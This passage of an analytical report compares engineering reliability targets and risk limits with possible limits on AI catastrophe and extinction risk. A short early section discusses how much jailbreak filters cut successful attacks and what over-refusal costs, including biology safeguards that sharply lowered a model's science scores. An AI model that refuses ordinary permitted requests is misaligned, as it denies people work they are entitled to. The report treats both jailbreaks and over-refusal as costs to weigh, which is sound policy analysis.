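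Like xAI's answer rate, however, these test results do not measure harm. The first filter reduced successful attempts by a factor of twenty, but for an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, it reduced the chance of at least one success by only about a tenth. The two-stage filter did much better, but testers found its one weakness in a different exercise, so the two results can't be used to calculate what the improvement cost.

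Wrongly refusing harmless requests also has a cost. If a chatbot receives a billion harmless requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, it makes 500,000 wrong refusals a day. If each one wastes 10 cents' worth of somebody's time, the total cost is about $18 million a year, more than the $10 million assumed above for a tenfold cut.

Safeguards can burden a small group of users heavily. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. The effect on scientists was much larger. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports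 that the safeguards reduced the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. Anthropic reduced the false alarms in the later Fable 5.1 but kept a wide safety margin for computer security, where the model had become more capable.

Delay may be the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. In June 2026 OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks while US officials reviewed security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Two months later, the company slowed development of its next model, Astra, until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each week of delay costs its developer about $19 million in revenue. Society may lose less than the developer because customers can use other models in the meantime, but it may lose more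 if the new model would have sped up medical research.

Companies also have to pay to find out how safe a model is. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability that are becoming too expensive to build because they need so much computing, and testers who now get days instead of weeks. JCSS discusses a milder form of this problem in inspections, which add to costs but reduce uncertainty, and concludes that general rules are difficult to give.

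The JCSS advice on uncertainty would be risky to apply to AI. If large uncertainty loosened the target as it does for earthquakes, developers who knew least about their models would get the most lenient limits. Engineers can do little to make earthquakes more predictable, but a developer can often learn more about its model by testing it. The advice on existing structures also transfers poorly. A developer can often add a filter to a model on its own servers without rebuilding anything, so it has a weaker case for a looser limit after release. If it has published the model's weights, however, it can't add a filter to other people's copies.

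### How much to spend against an AI catastrophe

Economists have also asked how much society as a whole should spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing this risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

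In the model, society chooses how much income to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. It keeps spending until the last dollar is worth as much as the lives it can expect to save. This gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of average consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

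The full model gives more. Jones's main case has these inputs:

- a 1% risk of extinction over ten years if nobody spends anything
- half of that risk impossible to remove at any price
- spending equal to one full year's GDP removing half of the rest
- no value placed on future generations

The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion a year.

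| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Better safeguards can lower the best spending as well as raise it, because effective ones finish the job sooner.

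Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Raising the top of the starting risk range to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 13%.

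These results strongly support spending more than the world does now, since even the low end of the main cases is very large, but they are a much weaker guide to how much more. Jones chose plausible ranges for the effectiveness of spending, and no experiment has measured it. By Jones's rough rule for when to spend nothing, if spending were five times less effective, the recommended amount in the main case would fall from 15.8% to zero. The same gap exists for the jailbreak filters, where nobody knows what it takes to reduce actual harm by a given amount.

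The simple formula assumes that a developer can always buy another tenfold cut in risk. In Jones's main case, even unlimited spending only halves the risk. If that is right, a regulator could not reach a target far below the current risk by requiring more safeguards, and would have to decide whether anyone should build the system at all.

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be justified if AI also reduced death rates. A summary and extension of that paper adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

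*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a stricter limit under more optimistic assumptions about growth. Even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop it only if an immediate, one-time risk of extinction were below 0.28%. In the same model, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk near the bottom of the range that AI experts give.

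The 0.28% limit is about 1 in 360, looser than the EN 1990 target of 1 in 2,000 for the collapse of a barn over 50 years. It is looser because the planner can avoid the risk only by giving up decades of extraordinary growth, whereas a barn's owner can strengthen the barn for little money and still have it. If waiting a few years would make the same growth safer, the planner would give up much less and should set a lower limit.

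### Losses that nobody can rebuild

Rackwitz's calculation assumes that somebody rebuilds after every failure. Nobody would rebuild after human extinction, and a collapse of civilisation might take centuries to repair. Dropping the assumption hardly changes the result, however. If a failure can happen only once, the discounted expected loss is P × H / (γ + P) instead of P × H / γ, which is about 3% lower with 3% interest and a yearly P of 1 in 1,000.

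The main difficulty is interpreting the average loss. In the table above, a 1 in 2.3 million yearly chance of losing $10 trillion is equivalent to losing $4.3 million every year with certainty. This equivalence is reasonable for someone writing a building code that covers millions of buildings, because only some will fail and the total loss will stay close to the expected figure. But there is only one civilisation, so there are no other cases to average over. The economic models partly allow for this by giving extra weight to large losses, but somebody also has to choose that weight.

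H is also hard to bound. Counting only people alive today, as Jones's main case does, gives a large but finite loss. Counting everyone who might live in the future can make H so large that the best P is practically zero and almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on a principle that demands such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They add that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. That is a good argument for acting now, but it doesn't set a target, since the best P still moves in proportion to the value of H a government picks.

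A yearly target calculated from expected cost also leaves out the value of what a society might learn by waiting. A developer who postpones a release can still go ahead later with better information, but an extinction can't be undone. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a new technology later when its costs are irreversible.

Structural engineers have similar doubts about buildings. JCSS notes that cost optimisation works mainly when economic losses outweigh deaths and injuries, and that the best level of safety is more controversial when they don't. Köhler argues that society's preferences for protecting life can't depend on a venture's potential economic benefit. ISO 2394 accordingly allows the cheapest design only if it also meets a minimum level of safety for the people inside.

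## Limits on risk to life, and who sets them

The result of a cost calculation depends on whether the designer includes deaths and what price they put on each one. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, warn that a building that meets the cost-based JCSS targets may not protect life well enough. Their work is the basis for the minimum safety level in the 2015 edition of ISO 2394.

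Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021) leave deaths out of the cost calculation in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, because different ways of pricing a death can lead to inconsistent targets. They calculate one reliability index (β) from costs and another from limits on fatality risk, and use the higher as the target. If the cheapest design has a β of 3.7 and the safety limit requires 4.2, the target is 4.2.

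### Risk to one person

Individual risk is the probability that a hazard kills a particular person within a year. Suppose a worker spends a quarter of the year's hours in an office block, and a collapse would kill one in five of the people inside. If the block just meets the JCSS target of 13 in a million per year, the worker's risk is 13 × 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.65 in a million.

That is just under the limit of 1 in a million per year that many regulators use, according to Koessler and colleagues. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) surveys rules around the world and reports other limits. Hong Kong allows 10 in a million per year for people near a hazardous installation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows about 0.5 in a million for people near a reactor. It set that limit at 0.1% of the risk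 of dying in any kind of accident, which was then about 500 in a million.

A limit on individual risk doesn't restrict how many people a hazard may kill in total. If a chatbot has 100 million users and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying from its advice, the chatbot meets the usual limit but kills about 100 people a year.

### Many deaths in one accident

Regulators therefore often add a limit on societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill several people at once. They draw this limit as a line on a graph called an F–N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

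For fixed industrial sites, the Dutch limit is F = 10⁻³ / N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people and N is at least 10. Accidents that kill 10 or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, those that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years, and those that kill 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The upper limit in NFPA 59A, an American standard for liquefied natural gas plants, is F = 10⁻³ / N, which allows accidents that kill 1,000 or more people once in a million years.

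The power of N sets the slope of the line on a logarithmic graph. With a slope of −1, as in the American standard, an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times as rare, so F × N stays the same. The Dutch slope of −2 requires it to be a hundred times as rare, which reflects a special aversion to large accidents.

The limits for 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues give the most lenient figure as the acceptable level in British rules on transporting dangerous goods, although the British formula in the Federal Railroad Administration survey gives 1 in 10 million. The strictest limit is Swiss. Some of the gap arises because the British limit applies to a whole community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss one can apply to just 100 metres of road tunnel. A 5 km tunnel has 50 such sections, so it could be allowed 50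 times the risk of one section, which would still be 200 times stricter than the British formula.

The choice of unit is an even bigger problem for AI. At N = 1, the upper line for a gas plant allows one fatal accident in 1,000 years. The chatbot above, which meets the individual limit, would exceed that line by a factor of 100,000. A regulator can't apply a line meant for one site to a service with users all over the world.

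### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators often use two limits. In the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

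Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it in a year. A new safety system would halve the risk, saving an average of 0.2 lives over 40 years. At £2 million per life, the benefit is £400,000. A plain cost-benefit test would require the system only if it cost less than that. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must buy the system at any price up to £1.2 million.

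Critics call ALARP vague, and some say it encourages too much caution and stifles innovation. For AI, though, it has the advantage that its requirements tighten when safety measures get cheaper, as jailbreak filters did. A developer in the middle band would have had to consider the cheaper filter immediately, but would still have needed a risk estimate to know which band it was in.

### What a society should pay to save a life

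The life quality index sets a minimum level of safety by comparing what a measure costs with how much longer people live because of it. Faber gives the index as

L = g^q × ℓ

where g is the yearly income per person that a society could spend on safety, ℓ is life expectancy at birth, and q is the weight of income relative to lifetime. The weight comes from how much people work, since work trades free time for income. If w is the share of life spent working and b is the share of the economy's output that comes from labour, then

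q = w / (b × (1 − w))

In Faber's example for Switzerland, w is 0.112 and b is 0.722, so q is about 0.175. A safety measure is acceptable if it doesn't lower L, so society should pay at most g/q times the proportional gain in life expectancy. With g at 35,931 francs, a measure that lengthens the average life by 0.01%, or about three days, is worth up to 21 francs per person per year.

Lind (2003), in *Three criteria of acceptable risk*, offers a simpler rule that a safety measure should add more years of healthy life than the years of work needed to pay for it. By that rule, 1,000 years of work would be too much to save 20 people who each have 40 years left to live. Lind also found that the life quality index and the United Nations' Human Development Index lead to practically the same limits.

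To apply the life quality index to structures, engineers convert it into an amount per life saved, the societal willingness to pay (SWTP). Roubos, Allaix and colleagues (2019), in *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls*, give the resulting condition for an acceptable β:

−dPf/dβ ≤ C₁ (γ + ω) / (SWTP × N)

- −dPf/dβ is how fast the yearly failure probability falls as β rises
- C₁ is the cost of raising β by one
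- γ and ω are the discount rate and the yearly rate of obsolescence, as before
- N is the expected number of deaths if the structure fails

The condition holds once another small increase in β would cost at least SWTP for each life saved. Until then, the designer has to keep making the structure safer.

If C₁ is instead the cost of a tenfold cut in failure probability, as in the simple formula for the cost optimum, the highest acceptable probability is

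P = C₁ (γ + ω) / (SWTP × N × ln 10)

This is the formula for the cost optimum, except that the value of the lives alone replaces the total loss H. The minimum therefore matters most when the owner ignores deaths or undervalues the lives lost.

For the stadium roof, a tenfold cut in failure probability costs about €1,300, γ + ω is 5%, and a collapse would kill up to 1.7 people on average. An owner who counted only rebuilding, demolition and lost business, about €1.65 million, would accept a yearly failure probability of 1 in 58,000 (β = 4.1). If society should pay €3 million to save a life, the minimum β is 4.4, a yearly failure probability of 1 in 180,000. The full cost calculation already included deaths and gave a best β of up to 4.5, so this minimum would not have changed the result.

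ISO 2394 simplifies this to three values. K is the right-hand side of the condition above, except that C₁ is the cost of raising the safety factor rather than the cost of raising β.

| Relative cost of saving lives | K | Minimum yearly β | Pf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Medium | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Small | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

The three values of β equal the JCSS targets for minor consequences, so the minimum seldom overrides the cost optimum for a large building. The minimum matters for structures that are cheap to replace but hold many people.

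The minimums can also conflict. In a building with β = 3.1, the office worker from the earlier example would have a yearly risk of about 50 in a million, 50 times the usual individual limit. The life quality index tests whether safety spending would save enough lives to justify it, so it allows a higher risk where safety is expensive.

The gap is wider for AI. Suppose again that a tenfold cut in risk costs a developer $10 million a year, and that society should pay $2.5 million per life. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the index allows a yearly probability of about 1 in 580. The upper line for gas plants allows 1 in a million, so a regulator who used only the index would accept a risk about 1,700 times as high.

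### Extending the curve to a million deaths and beyond

Frontier AI could cause far more deaths than the accidents these limits cover. The table starts from a limit of 1 in a million per year for 1,000 deaths and uses each slope to extend it to larger numbers of deaths, up to eight billion, which is roughly everyone alive.

| Deaths | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
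| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million deaths, the choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 1,000. This matters less than the disagreement among regulators over the limit for 1,000 deaths, which spans a factor of 100,000. But for extinction, the slope changes the limit by a factor of eight million, so it matters more than which regulator's limit is used as the starting point.

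*The Economics of p(doom)* gives one reason for a steep slope. Humanity can survive the deaths of individuals because other people have children, but after extinction nobody is left to have them. Humanity may therefore reasonably fear one risk shared by everyone more than separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths. A slope of −1 also does not count the people who would have been born later.

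But regulators did not design these lines for catastrophes on this scale. The upper Swiss line stops at 10,000 deaths. Hong Kong treats any possible accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, which is in effect a limit of zero, and nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero. Nor could any test show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 8 trillion. Extending the lines mainly shows that a regulator who applied the logic of existing limits would set an extinction limit far below anything a developer could demonstrate.

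### Proposed limits for an AI catastrophe

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit of about 1 in 100 million per year for the risk of human extinction. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, he described this as roughly what the human race would accept as reasonable. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

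Both steps of that argument are open to question. The US benchmark for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point, though such damage need not harm the public. Russell then makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction, which would kill vastly more people than a meltdown. Under an F–N curve, the limit would tighten much more. These differences push the final limit in opposite directions, so any agreement with nuclear practice or an F–N curve would be partly luck.

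Russell also concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The same interview quotes AI company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but gives no time period for them. A 20% chance spread evenly over 20 years would be about 1.1% per year, which is 1 million to 11 million times Russell's limits.

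Other critics compare AI with building codes. A 10% chance of catastrophe is about 1,400 times the chance of collapse that EN 1990 allows for an ordinary building over 50 years, and a collapse kills only the people in or near one building. In 1978, when the yearly chance of a storm toppling the Citicorp Center in New York was estimated at 1 in 16, engineers treated it as an emergency. The comparison shows how far the executives' estimates are from ordinary engineering practice. It doesn't give a limit for AI, because the building target also depends on how cheaply an engineer can make a building stronger.

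The main reply is that AI's benefits could be large enough to justify more risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit, if regulators weigh those benefits when setting it. A company can't then use the same benefits to justify exceeding the limit.

How much looser the limit is depends heavily on the planner's assumed risk aversion. The 0.28% limit from *The Economics of p(doom)* is for a risk aversion of 1.5. Other values give very different limits for the same 30% growth when future welfare counts for 3% less each year.

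| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28%, or 1 in 360 |
| 2 | 0.001%, or 1 in 87,000 |

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it equals 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so enough growth can outweigh almost any danger. When it is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, and people who are already fairly well off have little to gain from becoming immensely rich.

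The paper argues for values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support them. Even at a value of 2, the planner accepts far more risk than Russell, whose limit of 1 in 100 million per year adds up to 1 in a million over a century. Economic growth alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable, since reasonable values of a single parameter give results from 1 in 360 to 1 in 87,000.

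### What the public would accept

A survey could test Russell's claim about what the human race would accept. So far the clearest public signal is alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported over 110 million views of a post in which Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A view count doesn't measure how many readers agreed, or what risk they would tolerate in return for, say, a cure for cancer.

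A useful survey would have to state the harm, the period and the benefit, but its wording could still change the answers. Faber cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people's preferences depend strongly on how a choice is framed. Many respondents would also struggle to choose between a limit of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 100 million. Regulators would probably learn more by asking them to choose between concrete policies, such as a two-year delay or a faster release with less testing.

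The risks that people already take are a poor substitute for a survey of which risks they would accept. Drivers choose to drive, benefit from the trip and can slow down, so their behavior reveals little about whether people would accept a risk imposed by a company whose product they may never use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used both comparisons with other risks and public consultation to set its safety goals, and an AI regulator could do the same.

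### Who chooses the limit

AI developers mostly choose their own limits, whereas an engineering firm can't choose a looser limit on the probability of collapse for its own buildings. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limits for AI, partly because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less incentive to choose a strict limit.

The acceptable probability of failure could vary enormously depending on who sets it. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and that their careers point to an unusually high tolerance for risk. In its table, someone with a risk aversion of 1 accepts about 40,000 times as much extinction risk as someone with a risk aversion of 2. If the first person decides for the second, the second bears a risk they would have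 refused.

Competition may also push companies to take more risk than their leaders would choose. Russell told Fortune (2026) that each chief executive of a major AI company wants to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its leader. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell reads such statements as a signal that government needs to step in. In an NDTV interview, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

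The way companies measure risk can make this problem worse. Many prefer to count only marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each of ten developers can argue that an attacker could get the same help from the other nine, so its own model adds almost no risk. All ten could pass a strict limit while the total risk stayed high. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator could prevent this by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it among developers.

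Regulators have weaknesses too. They usually know less than developers about what a model can do, and a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors may choose a lenient limit. When a national authority sets safety limits for buildings, most of the people at risk are citizens it answers to. But a pandemic that began with an AI model's help could kill people in countries that had no say in the limit.

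### People who bear the risk without the benefit

Existing rules often allow more risk for people who have chosen it. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, limits the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for a ship's crew and 1 in 10,000 for people on shore. To protect people who can't easily leave, NFPA 59A keeps schools and hospitals out of areas where the yearly risk of death is above 0.3 in a million, but it allows other public places where the risk is up to 50 in a million.

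An AI regulator could use similar groups. A programmer who gives a coding agent access to a personal computer has accepted some risk and can revoke that access. A hospital patient may not know that an AI system ranked the waiting list, and a child may not understand what a chatbot can get wrong. People who never use AI have consented least, so the strictest limit should apply to harms that could reach them.

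Average risk can be low even when a few people face a high risk. The Federal Railroad Administration survey describes a pipeline that avoids cities but passes close to a small community. The expected number of deaths is low, yet the people beside the pipeline may face an unacceptable risk. A chatbot could likewise be safe for nearly everyone but dangerous for users in a mental health crisis. A limit on individual risk protects those users only if the developer calculates the risk for the people most at risk.

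Faber has a more basic objection to the idea of acceptable risk. Faber argues that nobody may knowingly kill another person, even an unknown member of a group, so debating how many such deaths are acceptable is meaningless. Faber would ask instead whether society is spending its money where it saves the most life. This is a good way to divide a safety budget, but it doesn't remove the problem of consent, because a company that has made every worthwhile safety improvement still exposes other people to the remaining risk.

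A regulator who uses the life quality index must also decide whose income to count. In Faber's figures for 2008, the amount worth spending to save a life was about 19 times as high in the United States as in India, and more than 200 times as high as in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The acceptable failure probability is inversely proportional to this amount, so a regulator who used India's figure would allow about 19 times as much risk as one who used the American figure. Each country can use its own figure for buildings, but a frontier model exposes people in all three countries to the same catastrophe, and a looser limit would be hard to justify on the grounds that many of those at risk are poor. The American figure is the safer choice, particularly since the companies that earn the revenue are mostly in rich countries.

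## Calibration to past practice, and what the numbers mean

Code writers can derive a target failure probability from cost calculations or from limits on risk to life, but they have mostly worked out how reliable existing structures were and set the target close to that.

### Targets taken from existing designs

The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes how American researchers chose a target β of 3.0 over 50 years for ordinary parts of buildings, such as beams. They calculated the reliability of many parts that engineers had designed by traditional methods and based the target on the results. They set other targets relative to this one. Connections between beams got a target of about 4.0 so that a beam would fail before its joints, and the extra strength cost little.

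From 1979, the factors in a new American code for offshore oil platforms were calibrated to reproduce the platforms engineers were already building. The resulting β values ranged from 2.0 to 2.8, which correspond to failure probabilities over 20 years of 1 in 44 to 1 in 390. Vrouwenvelder lists calibration to previous codes as one source of target values, alongside economics, human safety and the environment.

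This method doesn't show that the level is right. The argument for it is that people have lived with these structures for decades, few have collapsed, and the public seems content, but the National Academies report acknowledges that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept. If the old designs were wastefully strong, a target fitted to them is too strict, and the mistake will go unnoticed because excess strength doesn't cause collapses.

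### How evenly the Eurocodes distribute safety

Köhler and colleagues tested how close designs that follow the Eurocodes come to the target of β = 3.8 over 50 years. Their 810 design cases covered nine combinations of material and type of failure, such as steel beams in bending and masonry walls. The cases differed in how much of the load came from the structure's own weight and how much from wind, snow, or people and furniture. They sized each design with the code's partial factors, calculated its β, and averaged the results, giving more weight to common kinds of structure.

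The average β was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000, so one structure can be about 2,400 times as likely to fail as another that follows the same rules.

Averaging β also makes the code look safer than averaging failure probabilities would, because the weakest designs contribute most of the failures. The standard deviation of β across the cases was 0.46. If β were normally distributed, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 2,900, nearly five times the target, even though the average β almost meets its own target.

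National choices widen the range. The Eurocodes offer three formulas for combining loads, and each country picks one. The figure of 3.74 applies to the strictest formula. The other two give averages of 3.51 and 3.48, with slightly less scatter. A separate JRC study found β values from 2.9 for a steel and concrete floor slab under Latvia's rules to 6.8 for a masonry wall under the United Kingdom's.

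Köhler and colleagues then searched for load factors that would bring every case closer to the target.

| Load | Present factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |
| People and furniture | 1.50 | 1.60 |

The new factors cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. Around an average β of 3.8, designs one standard deviation above and below the average differ in failure probability by a factor of about 40 under the current factors, and would differ by a factor of about 7 under the new ones.

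The present code uses the same factor for all variable loads, although snow is much harder to predict than furniture. Light roofs that carry mostly snow therefore tend to be less reliable than heavy concrete floors. If snow makes up 80% of a roof's load, the new factors would require the roof to be 44% stronger. A floor whose own weight makes up 80% of the load could be 8% weaker.

### Why the factors stayed where they were

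The European Commission's 2024 background report discusses the same recalibrated factors but advises caution about "such a jump". Formichi quotes its three reasons: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

*A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, by Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), supports the first reason. Engineers take wind and snow loads from national maps, and in several countries the maps give higher loads than the data justify. Eurocode designs meet the target once the calculation includes this margin, and higher factors seem necessary only when it is left out. Köhler and colleagues left it out by assuming that the loads engineers start from have exactly a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. However, a map would have to overstate the snow load by 57%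 for a factor of 1.5 to protect a roof as well as 2.35 does, so the margin may explain only part of the gap in some places.

The track record is also evidence. If a country had 10,000 structures with a β of 2.4, about 80 should collapse within 50 years, and people would notice. Köhler and colleagues report that after roughly 20 years of the Eurocodes, nobody has found higher failure rates in countries that chose the weaker formulas. But a good record can't show that the average is right to within a factor of two or three. Taken at face value, the strictest formula implies about two collapses a year among a million buildings and the weakest about five, a difference that could be hard to detect.

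Köhler and colleagues worry more about waste, because a code that makes some structures far stronger than necessary uses material that would do more good elsewhere. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a calculated probability is reliable enough to justify changing rules that seem to work.

### Why the probability is nominal

A nominal probability is a failure probability calculated under a code's agreed assumptions, and it may differ from the observed failure rate. It can change greatly with those assumptions. The 6 m beam from the start of this report had a β of 4.2, which corresponds to a nominal failure probability of 1 in 75,000 per year. If code writers had assumed standard deviations a quarter larger for every load and strength, the same beam would have a β of about 3.4, or a probability of 1 in 2,600 per year.

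A code with these larger standard deviations and a target of 3.4 would produce the same beam as the original code with its target of 4.2. The target therefore can't be interpreted without the assumptions that go with it. Köhler describes the reliability requirement as relative to a simplified model of the structure rather than absolute.

More data would help only up to a point. The shape of the distributions also matters, as it did for the beam. JCSS's *Annex D*, which explains how to interpret the probabilities in the committee's model code, notes that determining the shape would take unrealistic amounts of data. The committee therefore standardises the shapes, so that two engineers who analyse the same structure at least start from the same assumptions.

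### Gross errors

The calculation also leaves out gross errors, such as a designer forgetting a load or a builder omitting steel bars. Formichi's slides quote a note in the new EN 1990 that the standard makes no allowance for such errors. An annex instead gives guidance on design quality, independent checks, construction quality and site inspections.

Gross errors may cause most failures. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) reviews decades of research and reports that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error. The studies differ on whether more of the errors occur in design or construction, but overall the two phases contribute roughly equal numbers. For example, part of a car park under construction at Eindhoven Airport collapsed in 2017, and investigators concluded that those involved had failed to understand the consequences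 of the floor design.

Suppose the calculated probability correctly covers every failure that doesn't involve an error. The true failure rate is then 2.5 times the calculated one if errors cause 60% of all failures, and ten times the calculated one if they cause 90%.

Larger partial factors are a poor remedy for human error. A beam with 10% more steel may survive a small mistake in the load, but not a missing support. Ren cites the American engineer Bruce Ellingwood, who argued that changing partial factors can't deal with human error effectively and that engineers should address it through quality assurance. Thorburn and MacArthur go further, arguing that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk, because gross errors are the greatest danger to the public.

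### Calculated and observed collapse rates

Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, compared calculated failure probabilities with how often structures collapse. For each of eight types of structure, Proske divided the median calculated probability by the median observed collapse frequency.

| Structure | Calculated, per million per year | Observed, per million per year | Calculated / observed |
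|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 200 | 117 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 346 | 302 | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 530 | 215 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 1,350 | 814 | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 280 | 33 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 123 | 94 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 20.4 | 23.1 | 0.9 |

(Proske prints a ratio of 2.5 for stadiums, which doesn't match the two frequencies beside it.)

All the types except nuclear plants collapse less often than calculated, typically about half as often. Proske attributes the difference to sources of safety that the calculations leave out, such as cautious assumptions and quality control. The nuclear result is too uncertain to count as an exception. At the observed rate, the world's roughly 600 plants would have one failure about every 72 years, so one accident more or fewer could reverse the result.

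The close agreement for bridges is partly luck. Floods and river erosion cause most bridge collapses, whereas design standards rely largely on checks of individual parts, such as whether a beam can resist bending. For buildings, Proske left out collapses in single earthquakes, although earthquakes are a major cause of collapse. The data also vary in quality and mix structures of all ages, many of which owners have since strengthened. Proske acknowledges that using collapse frequencies to test safety is still under discussion.

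Ren reports the opposite pattern, with many researchers saying that structures fail more often than calculated, usually because of human error. Proske, however, finds that poor design and quality control now play only a minor role in failures in industrialised countries. Part of the disagreement may come from how investigators classify failures. If a flood washes away a bridge whose designer never considered erosion, one investigator may blame the flood and another the designer. Also, many of the surveys Ren reviews date from the 1970s and 1980s and count damage and defects as well as collapses.

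If both sets of numbers were right, the calculations would overestimate collapse rates by far more than Proske's ratios suggest. Each year, 3.3 in a million buildings collapse. If errors cause 60–90% of those collapses, only 0.3 to 1.3 in a million have causes that the calculations cover, and the calculated rate of 10.6 in a million is 8 to 32 times too high. Calculated and observed rates may be similar only because the calculations leave out both gross errors and hidden margins, two large omissions that nearly cancel out.

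### Can a nominal number guide decisions?

Engineers have used these probabilities for more than 50 years and still disagree about what they mean (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, 2025). JCSS considers three interpretations in its annex.

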